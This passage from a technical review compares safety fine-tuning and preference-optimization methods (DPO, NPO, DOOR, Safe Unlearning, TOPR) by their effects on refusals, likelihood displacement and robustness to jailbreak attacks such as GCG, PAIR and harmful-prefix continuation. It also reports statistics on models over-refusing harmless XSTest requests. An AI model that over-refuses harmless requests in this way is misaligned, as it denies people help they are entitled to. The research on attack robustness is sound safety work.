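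The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. Several groups had found that DPO made models worse at mathematics, where almost any displacement leads to a wrong answer. A model can refuse in countless ways, so refusals must be vulnerable for a different reason. After moderate safety training, a model still gives harmful answers a substantial probability, so they are among the most likely alternatives when refusals become less likely.

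There is also evidence that the push against rejected responses helps. Wang and colleagues had tested whether NPO's updates moved a model towards its final answers. They ran the same test on DPO, examining the pull towards the preferred response and the push against the rejected one separately.

On new prompts from the training distribution, the pull caused nearly all of the model's movement towards its final answers. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the pull moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the push moved it away from them. Later in training, the two switched roles. This happened in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Since the push mattered much only on unfamiliar prompts, Wang and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

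That link is still only a suggestion, because a model can move towards its final answers without moving towards good ones, as happened with the SORRY-Bench models. A more direct test supports the weaker claim that the push and the pull are both useful. Removing the push early in training, or the pull late in training, lowered the model's win rate, even though each was working against the move towards the final answers at that stage.

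Wang and colleagues used this pattern to design a schedule that starts with only the pull toward preferred responses and gradually shifts to only the push away from rejected ones. The schedule raised win rates on a general helpfulness test for all three models they tried, including one with 8 billion parameters. They did not measure refusals. A developer worried about displacement would need to test a penalty-only final phase carefully, because it removes the term that supports the preferred response.

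### Limits on the rejected response

Several DPO variants from 2025 and 2026 still push down the probability of rejected responses, but they limit that push. Their papers report results on helpfulness, reasoning and image description, but none repeats the refusal experiment.

One approach lets the penalty fade with the probability of the rejected response, as unlikelihood training does. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a cooling weight:

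w_c = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor)/τ)

Here ℓ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor is a threshold, and τ sets how gradually the weight changes around it. The weight is one half at the threshold and approaches zero as ℓ falls further below it. The weight depends on the response's absolute probability, corrected for length, so it can be small from the first step if the response was already unlikely before training.

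Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that handles images and text, scored 142.6 on a standard image captioning test after training with this method, compared with 136.9 after DPO and 128.8 before training (higher is better). On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it scored 74.6% with the method and 71.1% with DPO. The method also adds a gentler first stage of training and relies mainly on on-policy rejected responses, so these gains don't come from the cooling weight alone.

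#### A different measure of distance

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the fault in how DPO measures the model's distance from the reference model. DPO derives from an objective that rewards preferred responses and penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. The penalty for each response depends on a function f of its likelihood ratio r. In DPO, f(r) = r log r, which is lowest when r is about 0.37.

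This minimum would do little harm if the penalty covered every possible response, because the probabilities must add up to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to an objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the training data, so probability can shift to other responses without penalty. If some response outside the data has a reward at least as high, every response in the data, including the preferred ones, ends up with at most 37% of its original probability.

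Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses f(r) = (log r)²/2, which is lowest when r is 1. In the DPO loss, this replaces log r with (log r)/r for both responses. If the preferred response has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, a further small change in its log-probability affects the quantity inside the sigmoid 33 times as much as in DPO, so the loss resists further falls much more strongly.

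The penalty on the rejected response first grows for the same reason, then drops abruptly. It is almost zero once the rejected response is about 300 times less likely than at the start, if β is 0.01, the value used in the experiments, and the preferred response is unchanged. At that point, DPO's penalty would still be almost at full strength.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model:

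| Passes through the data | Win rate with SquaredPO | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but at 51% the model was barely better than before training. DPO was slightly ahead after one pass, though the difference was within the margin of error and the settings were typical for DPO.

Preferred responses still lost probability with SquaredPO, but less than with DPO. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. Placing the minimum at 1 or above is necessary to avoid this kind of displacement, but Pipano and colleagues have not shown that it is sufficient.

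#### A floor under the preferred response

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, changes only the rejected response's ratio. It replaces r₂ in the DPO loss with

λr₂ + (1 − λ)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. However unlikely the rejected response becomes, this quantity never falls below 1 − λ, so pushing the response down further soon stops paying off. The change also multiplies the penalty by λr₂/(λr₂ + 1 − λ). With λ at one half, the setting that worked best, the factor is r₂/(1 + r₂), which is exactly half of NPO's weight with β = 1. Bounded-DPO thus adds to DPO the same kind of fading that NPO introduced in unlearning.

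The floor on the rejected side also protects the preferred response. The loss now depends on r₁ divided by λr₂ + (1 − λ), which equals 1 at the start. If the loss never rises, this quotient never falls below 1, so r₁ is always at least 1 − λ. With λ at one half, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. The proof covers only training on a single pair with a loss that falls at every step. With thousands of pairs, an update for one pair can raise the loss on another.

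Bounded-DPO's practical gains over DPO were modest. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and measured how well they followed instructions such as length limits. The 500-million-parameter model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 and 72.7. The smaller model also solved 30.0% of school mathematics problems with Bounded-DPO, compared with 27.5% with DPO. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

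The guarantee covers only the exact wording of the preferred response, which is a tiny share of the ways a model might refuse. The recorded refusal could keep half of its probability while the model's overall chance of refusing fell much further. When both responses in a pair are refusals, Bounded-DPO would also still start by penalizing one of them, at half of DPO's strength, and the penalty would fade only as that refusal became less likely.

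## Bounded penalties on harmful answers in safety fine-tuning

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests NPO more directly than experiments with invented authors or with pairs of refusals, which each cover only part of a safety developer's task. Its method, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), trains a chat model on refusals, penalizes harmful answers with NPO, and uses ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities. The team includes two of NPO's four inventors.

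### Learning a refusal while forgetting an answer

Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻. With r₂ as the likelihood ratio of the harmful answer, the DOOR loss is

L = −log π(y⁺ | x, start of y⁻) + (2/β) log(1 + r₂^β)

The first term is ordinary supervised training on the refusal, except that the request is followed by the first few tokens of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and the model learns to refuse from there. Without such examples, refusal training often affects mainly the first words of a reply, and a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. The second term is the NPO loss. Zhao and colleagues also add a retain loss on ordinary instructions, weighted four times as heavily as the DOOR loss.

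Differentiating the loss, and leaving out the harmful beginning for brevity, gives

−∇L = ∇ log π(y⁺) − w ∇ log π(y⁻), where w = 2r₂^β/(1 + r₂^β)

The pull towards the refusal always has a weight of 1, while the penalty has NPO's fading weight. (The gradient printed in the paper omits the 2, which comes from the factor 2/β in the loss, and so makes the penalty look half as strong as it is.)

In DPO, the pull and the penalty share the weight r₂^β/(r₁^β + r₂^β), where r₁ is the likelihood ratio of the refusal. Suppose the harmful answer becomes less likely while the refusal's probability stays the same. With β at 0.5, the value in the experiments, the weights are:

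| Harmful answer's ratio r₂ | DPO, pull and penalty | DOOR, pull towards the refusal | DOOR, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

In the last row, DPO has almost stopped training the refusal, although the refusal is no more likely than at the start. DOOR continues to train it because, as in any supervised training, its gradient becomes small only once the model has learned the refusal.

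Zhao and colleagues expect a second advantage. If each response counts as a single token with logit z, the same gradient becomes

−∇L = ∇z(y⁺) − w ∇z(y⁻) − (1 − w) E[∇z]

The average E runs over the model's own predictions. The last term lowers all logits slightly, which might help refusals carry over to unfamiliar prompts. However, restoring the missing 2 gives 1 − w = (1 − r₂^β)/(1 + r₂^β). This is zero at the start of training and grows only as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so this benefit cannot appear in the first steps.

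### Results for Llama and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT, two open chat models that already had some safety training. They took 400 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, a similar benchmark. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned on 110 harmful examples wrote the harmful answers. A developer with records of real misbehaviour could skip this fine-tuning step. They checked every pair by hand, added 400 ordinary instructions as a retain set, and trained for ten passes.

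For the main test, they gave the models new SORRY-Bench requests along with the beginning of a harmful answer, and a judge model classified each continuation as harmful or not. They also ran two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. They measured general ability with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and used XSTest to measure how often the models refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

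Each cell below gives the percentage for Llama, then for Gemma:

| Method | Harmful after a harmful beginning | Harmful under GCG | HellaSwag accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 57.7 / 53.6 | 40.9 / 42.2 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 56.4 / 47.8 | 45.6 / 43.8 |
| Supervised refusals only | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 56.4 / 51.3 | 39.6 / 40.0 |
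| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 56.5 / 50.4 | 40.7 / 40.7 |
| DOOR with token weights | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 57.3 / 50.7 | 44.0 / 44.0 |

DOOR did better than DPO in every column, though part of the gap may come from scaling. The DPO loss in this comparison has no factor 1/β, so its gradient weight on the refusal started at 0.25, compared with 1 for DOOR. The retain loss had the same weight in both.

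When an answer began harmfully, the DPO models also gave the recorded refusals a lower probability than the original models had. This drop, called likelihood displacement, occurred even though each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. The DPO models still produced far fewer harmful answers than the original models, so the displacement was not catastrophic here.

Safety improved most during the first pass through the data. General ability usually fell during that pass and then recovered, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the retain loss. With DPO, further training did more damage.

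### How much of the gain comes from the penalty

The supervised baseline uses the same refusals and the same kind of harmful beginnings as DOOR, but no penalty. It cut Llama's rate of harmful continuations from 54.7% to 7.1%, and adding the penalty lowered the rate only to 5.5%. Supervised training therefore achieved 97% of DOOR's improvement on this test. On Gemma, the penalty added a tenth of a percentage point. NPO without refusal training did about as well as DPO, and both did clearly worse than supervised training.

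The penalty may add so little because it fades so early. NPO computes its ratio over the whole answer, so if each of 100 tokens becomes only 10% less likely, r₂ falls to about 0.00003. With β at 0.5, the penalty weight is then 0.01. This early fading protects the model but also limits what it can learn from the harmful answer.

The penalty helped more against attacks that differed from the training examples. Under GCG, it reduced harmful answers by a further 5 percentage points on both models, or about 20 of HarmBench's 400 requests. Supervised training alone had reduced Gemma's rate by only 3.4 points. Under AutoDAN, Llama's rate was 13.6% with supervised training and 9.5% with DOOR.

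Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were much harder to stop. In 94 such conversations, Llama gave a harmful final answer 49 times before training, 48 times after supervised training and 46 times after DOOR. Zhao and colleagues prepared all of these attacks against the original models, so the results don't show how well DOOR would work against an attacker who adapts to the trained model.

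#### Token weights

A variant called W-DOOR gives some tokens of the refusal more weight than others. For each token, it compares the probability p* under a DPO-trained model with the probability p_ref under the reference model:

weight = (p*/p_ref)^(1/τ)

With τ at 5, a token that DPO made 32 times as likely gets twice the weight of one whose probability it left unchanged. Words that turn a reply towards refusal, such as "cannot", tend to get high weights.

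W-DOOR had the lowest rates of harmful continuations on both models. It also lowered the probability of later parts of harmful answers more than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because W-DOOR puts less weight on refusal tokens that also occur in harmful answers.

The penalty itself may be another cause. In the W-DOOR loss, each harmful token has its own likelihood ratio. If a token becomes 10% less likely, its penalty weight is still 0.97. If every token in a 100-token answer becomes 10% less likely, DOOR's weight for the answer is 0.01, so W-DOOR keeps penalizing much longer. W-DOOR also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 40.7% to 44.0%. Because it changes both the refusal training and the penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects.

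### When the refusal training is weaker

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhexin Zhang and colleagues (2024), a separate team from NPO's inventors, found a much larger effect. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines an NPO-style penalty, supervised refusals and a retain loss. They trained on only 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote the harmful answers. The retain set consisted of 1,000 ordinary conversations.

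They then tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 other HarmBench requests. PAIR is another automated attack, and the harmless requests come from XSTest. All figures except perplexity are percentages:

| Method | Harmful after a harmful beginning | Harmful under GCG | Harmful under PAIR | Harmless requests refused | Perplexity of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 87 | 73 | 80 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
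| Supervised refusals | 88 | 68 | 69 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| DPO, larger β | 12 | 34 | 48 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| DPO, smaller β | 0 | 2 | 14 | 35.6 | 855,000 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5.2 | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 4 | 15 | 29.6 | 589,000 |

Here, supervised training on refusals did almost nothing to prevent harmful continuations after a harmful beginning, but adding the penalty stopped all of them. The result differs from DOOR's largely because Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained refusals only directly after the request, whereas DOOR's supervised baseline also learned to refuse partway through a harmful answer. A penalty can therefore make up for a lack of examples that switch to a refusal partway through, but a developer who can write such examples gets most of the same protection on this test without a penalty.

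The two experiments agree better on GCG. In both, supervised training left a larger share of these attacks successful, and the penalty reduced that share. Zhang, Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that different attacks change the request a great deal, so a model that has learned to refuse one wording may not recognize another. The harmful answers remain similar, so a penalty on the answer can work whatever the request looks like.

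In the original model, harmful answers on different subjects have similar internal representations, and many share phrases or steps. This similarity may also explain why 100 examples protected the model on requests it had never seen. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of a typical opening word in the answer to an unseen harmful request fell from 0.23 to about 10^(−11). For a harmless question about business etiquette, a similar opening word kept a probability of 0.93.

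Safe Unlearning gave weaker protection where harmful answers have less in common. Many of the remaining failures under PAIR involved open-ended requests, such as for an article denying a historical atrocity, which a model can write in many different ways. The method was also weaker on requests whose harm depends on context or on a company's policy.

#### A very unlikely answer without a collapse

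The perplexities are surprisingly high for a bounded penalty. Uniform guessing would give Llama 3 a perplexity of about 128,000, so Safe Unlearning made harmful answers less likely than they would be under uniform guessing. In the unlearning experiments, models with similarly extreme perplexities were ruined. The Safe Unlearning model, however, scored 67.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with 67.8% for the model trained only on the retain set. A model can therefore assign extremely low probabilities to harmful text and keep its general ability, at least when it also trains on refusals and ordinary conversations.

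A smaller β delays the fading of the push against harmful answers. Of the two DPO runs, the one with the smaller β raised the perplexity of harmful answers from 2.2 to 855,000 and cut harmful answers under PAIR from 48% to 14%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.8% to 35.6%, and on Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, from 17.6% to 24.4%. Early fading limits these refusals but leaves the model easier to attack.

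### A controlled comparison on an artificial language

Experiments with real chat models can't easily separate the effect of a penalty from that of earlier safety training. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a small transformer on an artificial language. Each instruction combines operations with a string of symbols, and certain combinations count as unsafe. Safety fine-tuning teaches the model to answer unsafe instructions with a single empty token.

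They compared supervised training and DPO with an unlearning loss:

L = ℓ(y⁺) − γ ℓ(y⁻)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y⁺ is the empty token, y⁻ is the unsafe answer and γ is a positive constant. The second term is gradient ascent with a fixed weight.

DPO and unlearning separated the model's internal activations for safe and unsafe instructions more clearly than supervised training did. They also made its output on unsafe instructions less sensitive to small changes in the input and made the model harder to attack. This supports the view that penalizing bad answers has a benefit beyond that of training on good ones.

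An experiment by Jain and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They extended the weight change from supervised training further in the same direction, without any new training, and the model resisted attacks substantially better while keeping its performance on safe instructions. Some of the benefit of a penalty may therefore come simply from moving the weights further. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where the methods that most changed the model's predictions on harmful requests also protected it best.

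None of the three methods was secure. Attacks on one version of the DPO-trained model succeeded 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the type of attack. The successful attacks produced activations much like those of safe instructions, so the change that safety fine-tuning made to the model barely affected them.

### Plain gradient ascent on harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on harmful answers in a smaller set of experiments. Accuracy dropped substantially on HellaSwag and MMLU, and they advise against using the method for safety fine-tuning.

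Gradient ascent did more moderate damage in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), which applied it to harmful text as a baseline for three open models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the share of attack prompts that the model refused from 79.6% to 86.9% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 66.6% to 63.4%. On Qwen-3-8B, refusals rose from 67.4% to 84.3% and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.3%. The perplexity of ordinary text nearly doubled in both cases but stayed far below the astronomical values in unlearning experiments, probably because the ascent stopped before the model collapsed.

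The models refused more often after gradient ascent, even though it gave them no refusals to imitate. All three already refused most of the prompts, so refusals were likely alternatives that could gain the probability harmful answers lost. This favourable case of displacement depends on the model's existing safety training.

Li and colleagues propose to keep the ascent but restrict which weights it changes. They multiply each weight's update by two factors:

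- 1/(1 + 50f), where f measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to that weight.
- 1/(1 + 20h), where h is 1 if the weight does not currently help to produce the harmful text, and 0 if it does.

The second factor slows updates to the weights with h = 1 to about a twentieth of their normal speed. The aim is to weaken the parts of the model that produce harmful text instead of building new parts to suppress it, which further training could easily remove. The penalty weight does not decay.

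They tested each factor on Qwen2.5-3B, including after a short round of retraining:

| Version | Attack prompts refused | Refused after retraining | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.6% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Random restriction | 82.1% | 79.6% | 56.8% |
| Only the first factor | 90.5% | 81.2% | 58.5% |
| Only the second factor | 84.7% | 83.4% | 55.7% |
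| Both factors | 91.0% | 88.6% | 58.3% |

Plain gradient ascent raised the refusal rate by 16.7 percentage points, but after retraining the rate was only 2.9 points above the original model's. With both factors, nearly all of the gain remained after retraining. It is unclear how severe this test was, because Li and colleagues describe the retraining data as part of the harmful text in one place and as benign in another.

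The random restriction recovered 6 of the 7.5 points of accuracy that separate plain ascent from the full method, and about 70% of the difference in refusals after retraining. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing the model less, and the rest from choosing the weights carefully.

#### A collapse confined to unsafe topics

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, applied gradient ascent to Mistral-7B with 9,000 unsafe examples. A second loss term kept the model's predictions on 5,800 retain examples close to those of the reference model. The loss on the unsafe examples soon stopped changing. The model then repeatedly produced an answer heading with nothing beneath it on unsafe topics, though it remained coherent on harmless prompts.

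Hashemzadeh and colleagues give no scores for this experiment, so it shows only that such a local collapse can happen. The starting model likely explains the empty headings. Mistral-7B had little safety training and gave safe responses to only about 17% of harmful prompts in their tests, so it had little tendency to refuse when the harmful answers disappeared. The retain set protected ordinary conversation but didn't teach the model what to say about dangerous subjects.

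An empty answer would be a poor response to someone who asks about self-harm or an accidental poisoning, though some developers might accept it because it reveals no harmful information. Common tests can miss the problem, because a general exam contains few such questions and a safety judge may count an empty answer as safe. Training on refusals or safe explanations alongside the penalty gives the model a usable alternative.

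### Refusing harmless requests

A model can look safe on harmful prompts because it refuses too much. XSTest measures excessive refusal with harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Safe Unlearning raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest from 4.0% to 29.6%, while supervised training on refusals raised it only to 4.4%. At first sight, the penalty seems to have caused the entire increase.

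But supervised training can cause the same problem if it is strong enough. In *DualOptim+*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety instructions without any penalty. The share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 46.4% to 96.5%, and refusals on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 28.0%. Supervised training in the Safe Unlearning experiment used only 100 harmful requests and left the model open to most attacks. The model's low refusal rate partly reflects how little the training changed it.

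A fair comparison therefore needs methods that protect the model equally well. Circuit Breaker, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model's internal representations of harmful answers instead of penalizing their tokens. On Llama, it was about as hard to attack as Safe Unlearning but refused only 5.2% of the harmless requests. On Mistral, Circuit Breaker refused more, at 10.0% compared with 7.2% for Safe Unlearning. Protecting a model therefore doesn't require heavy over-refusal.

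DOOR looks better on this measure, with Llama refusing 40.9% of the prompts before training and 40.7% after, but these rates are not comparable with the others. Zhao and colleagues used 350 XSTest prompts, compared with 250 in the Safe Unlearning experiment, and their original model refused ten times as large a share. Their set may have included some of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse. If so, the overall refusal rate could stay the same even if the model's treatment of the harmless prompts changed.

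A model that over-refuses can still have the harmless knowledge. Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions on subjects close to the forgotten answers, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave useful answers to 97 of them. The same model refused nearly a third of XSTest, so it seems to react to alarming wording more than to the subject.

Longer training did not make over-refusal worse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and with W-DOOR, over-refusal fell as training continued. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point to a more direct remedy, which is to add harmless but alarming requests to the safety training. An ordinary retain set contains few of these, so it protects general ability without teaching the model where to stop refusing. Developers who add them have to measure over-refusal on different requests, because good results on the training examples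 would not show that the model had learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

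## Tapered off-policy REINFORCE on mathematics problems

Safety fine-tuning experiments have used from a hundred to a few thousand harmful answers. Reinforcement learning can supply far more penalized trajectories, because a model attempts each task many times and an automatic check scores every attempt. Mathematics suits this because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. The bad trajectories in the mathematics experiments are therefore incorrect solutions rather than harmful acts. The data also include correct solutions to many of the same problems, whereas a record of harmful behaviour may contain no good responses.

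### REINFORCE on stored trajectories

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of a trajectory's log-likelihood by its reward:

update = R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory and R(τ) is its reward. This is ordinary supervised training when the reward is 1, and gradient ascent with a penalty weight of 1 when the reward is −1.

A stored record lacks the brake that on-policy sampling provides. If μ(τ) is the probability of a trajectory under the model that produced the record, training on that record maximizes

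J = Σ_good μ(τ) log π(τ) − Σ_bad μ(τ) log π(τ)

The first sum can't rise above zero, but the second part has no upper limit, just as in gradient ascent.

Developers often deal with this by stopping training early or by adding a penalty for moving away from the model that produced the data. Le Roux and colleagues argue that these remedies work by partly or fully ignoring the bad trajectories. The model then learns less from each record before it needs new samples.

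### Full weight on good trajectories and a fading weight on bad ones

Le Roux and colleagues propose tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which gives every good trajectory a weight of 1 and every bad one a weight equal to the likelihood ratio π(τ)/μ(τ), capped at 1. The penalty on a bad trajectory therefore fades as it becomes less likely under π, much as in NPO.

Several older methods differ from TOPR only in these weights:

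| Method | Weight on a good trajectory | Weight on a bad trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on good trajectories | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without a ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | r | r |
| Truncated importance sampling | r, at most 1 | r, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | r, at most 1 |

Importance sampling, the classical correction, also weakens the push towards good trajectories that have become less likely. If a correct solution has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability under the current model, the update towards it has a weight of 0.01, and the model recovers it slowly. TOPR keeps the weight of good trajectories at 1.

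The cap on bad trajectories guards against the opposite problem, the very large ratios that long responses can produce.

#### Why the lower limit has to be zero

To find out what objective this rule maximizes, Le Roux and colleagues define a taper function for a ratio x with a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

- ρ(x) = a(1 + log(x/a)) if x is below a;
- ρ(x) = x if x lies between a and b;
- ρ(x) = b(1 + log(x/b)) if x is above b.

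The objective is the sum of μ(τ) × ρ(r) × R(τ) over all trajectories. The derivative of ρ(r) with respect to log r is r between the lower limit a and the upper limit b, a below that range, and b above it. These derivatives are the weights in the update.

For a bad trajectory, TOPR sets a to 0 and b to 1. As the ratio falls from 1 to 0, ρ also falls from 1 to 0 and can go no lower, so making the trajectory less likely can raise the objective by only a limited amount. If a were 0.01 instead, ρ would follow a logarithm at ratios below 0.01 and would have no lower limit. With a reward of −1, the objective would then have no upper limit.

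Le Roux and colleagues prove in general that the objective is bounded if the lower limit for bad trajectories is zero, but unbounded if the limit is positive and any reward is negative. A small positive limit would therefore only slow the drift. With a limit of 0.01, a forgotten trajectory would still receive a hundredth of the gradient ascent push on every pass.

Training on good trajectories with full weight is safe because 1 + log x is never greater than x, so the training raises a lower bound on the model's expected reward. When the reward is negative, the inequality reverses and the logarithm gives an upper bound. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises, which is another reason to treat good and bad trajectories differently.

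### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, which has 7,473 short school problems for training, and MATH, which has harder problems from high school competitions. The model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 32 to each MATH problem. Correct solutions received a reward of 1 and all others −1. The model then trained once on all these solutions, without generating new ones, so the data became more off-policy with every step.

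On GSM8K, REINFORCE without a ratio improved the model at first and then made it worse. By the end, most of its outputs were invalid, meaning they lacked the phrase "The answer is" that the scoring program searched for. PPO, a widely used method that stops updating on a response once its ratio has moved too far from 1, soon stopped making much progress. DPO did better than both but much worse than TOPR. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced invalid outputs.

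Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, mainly because it left more problems that the model seldom or never solved. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the share of problems the model solved on a single try.

TOPR also worked for judging solutions instead of writing them. Le Roux and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to check a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH problems. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and its share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. They did not train a judge on good examples alone for comparison, so we can't tell from this test how much the penalties contributed.

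#### What the wrong answers add

One explanation is that including wrong solutions shifts training towards harder problems. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in 15 of 16 attempts and a hard one in only one. Training on correct solutions alone uses 15 examples from the easy problem and one from the hard problem. Including wrong solutions gives each problem 16 examples, and giving wrong solutions a higher weight shifts training further towards the hard problem.

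The penalties may also reduce side effects on other responses. In the four-token example from the first section, a step towards D lowers the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. A step against A lowers A's logit by 0.40 and raises those of B, C and D by 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If one update includes both steps, the changes to B and C cancel, A's logit falls by 1 and D's rises by 1. Le Roux and colleagues derive this cancellation for whole trajectories. The cancellation is exact only when the good and bad trajectories have equal weight, so it weakens as the penalty fades, but by then little of the penalty remains to cause side effects.

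### Importance sampling without the cap

Plain importance sampling, which does not cap the ratio, performed as well as TOPR in the standard GSM8K experiment. This suggests that the cap was unnecessary, which counts against part of the argument.

Le Roux and colleagues found that the gradients in that run kept growing as training became more off-policy. The training software limited the damage by shortening any gradient with a length above 1 (a common safeguard called gradient clipping). It also helped that only about a third of the solutions were wrong.

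They then made both conditions harsher, with 60% wrong solutions and a clipping limit of 100. Plain importance sampling now made the model worse, raising its share of bad solutions from 12% to 31% by the end of training. TOPR also did worse than before but still improved on the original model. Since the test changed the data and the clipping limit together, it doesn't show which mattered more.

The original tie is not evidence against fading the penalty, because plain importance sampling also lets the penalty fall to zero with the ratio. REINFORCE, which doesn't fade the penalty, collapsed under the same standard clipping limit. The experiments therefore support a fading penalty more strongly than they support a cap. The cap seems to be more of a precaution for runs with many bad trajectories and loose safeguards.

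Keeping full weight on good trajectories is a similar safeguard. When bad trajectories greatly outnumber good ones, training tends to lower the probability of most of the recorded trajectories, including correct solutions. TOPR recovered from this, but truncated importance sampling did not, because its updates towards the correct solutions had also shrunk. When good trajectories carried more weight, the two methods performed almost identically, and truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak accuracy.

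### The balance of good and bad trajectories

REINFORCE usually subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the advantage, which measures how far a response scored above or below the baseline. The baseline makes on-policy updates less noisy without changing their average direction, but in off-policy training it changes what the model learns.

With rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline c, each good trajectory has an advantage of 1 − c and each bad one has −(1 + c). If a fraction p of the record is good, the good trajectories' share of the total weight is

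p̃ = p(1 − c)/(1 + (1 − 2p)c)

The effective proportion of good trajectories is their share of the total training weight. If half the trajectories are good, a baseline of 0.8 gives each good one a weight of 0.2 and each bad one a weight of 1.8, so the effective proportion is 10%. A baseline of −1 gives the bad trajectories zero weight, which removes them from training and raises the effective proportion to 100%.

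The most common baseline is the average reward, 2p − 1. The formula then gives an effective proportion of exactly 50% for any record that contains both kinds of trajectory.

Le Roux and colleagues tested other proportions with two sets of 50,000 GSM8K solutions, one with 10% correct and one with 50%. They varied the baseline to move each set's effective proportion of correct solutions between 1% and 100%. For both sets, accuracy peaked when the effective proportion was about 10% to 20% and dropped markedly above 50%. The best range on MATH was similar. TOPR therefore worked best when bad trajectories had four to nine times the total weight of good ones, before any fading.

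Training on more wrong solutions worked slightly but consistently better than giving a higher weight to fewer of them. Le Roux and colleagues applied this finding in a procedure they named Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. For each problem, they sampled 64 solutions, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen wrong ones. After several rounds of sampling and training, the model solved 79.6% of GSM8K problems on a single try, compared with 75.4% when they chose solutions uniformly. The procedure helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions to discard.

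These proportions are unlikely to carry over directly to harmful behaviour. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so a model may learn little from a second correct solution that it didn't learn from the first. Good responses to harmful requests vary more, and some requests should be refused while others need careful help.

### A lower baseline instead of a ratio

A developer who doesn't know the probabilities under the model that produced the record can't compute the ratio. Lowering the baseline offers another way to stabilize training. To explain its effect, Le Roux and colleagues rewrite the loss that REINFORCE minimizes on stored data:

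L = C + R⁺ KL(μ⁺‖π) − R⁻ KL(μ⁻‖π) − c KL(μ‖π)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The distributions μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the good and bad parts of the record, with each trajectory weighted by the size of its reward. R⁺ and R⁻ are the average contributions of good and bad rewards, and C is a constant.

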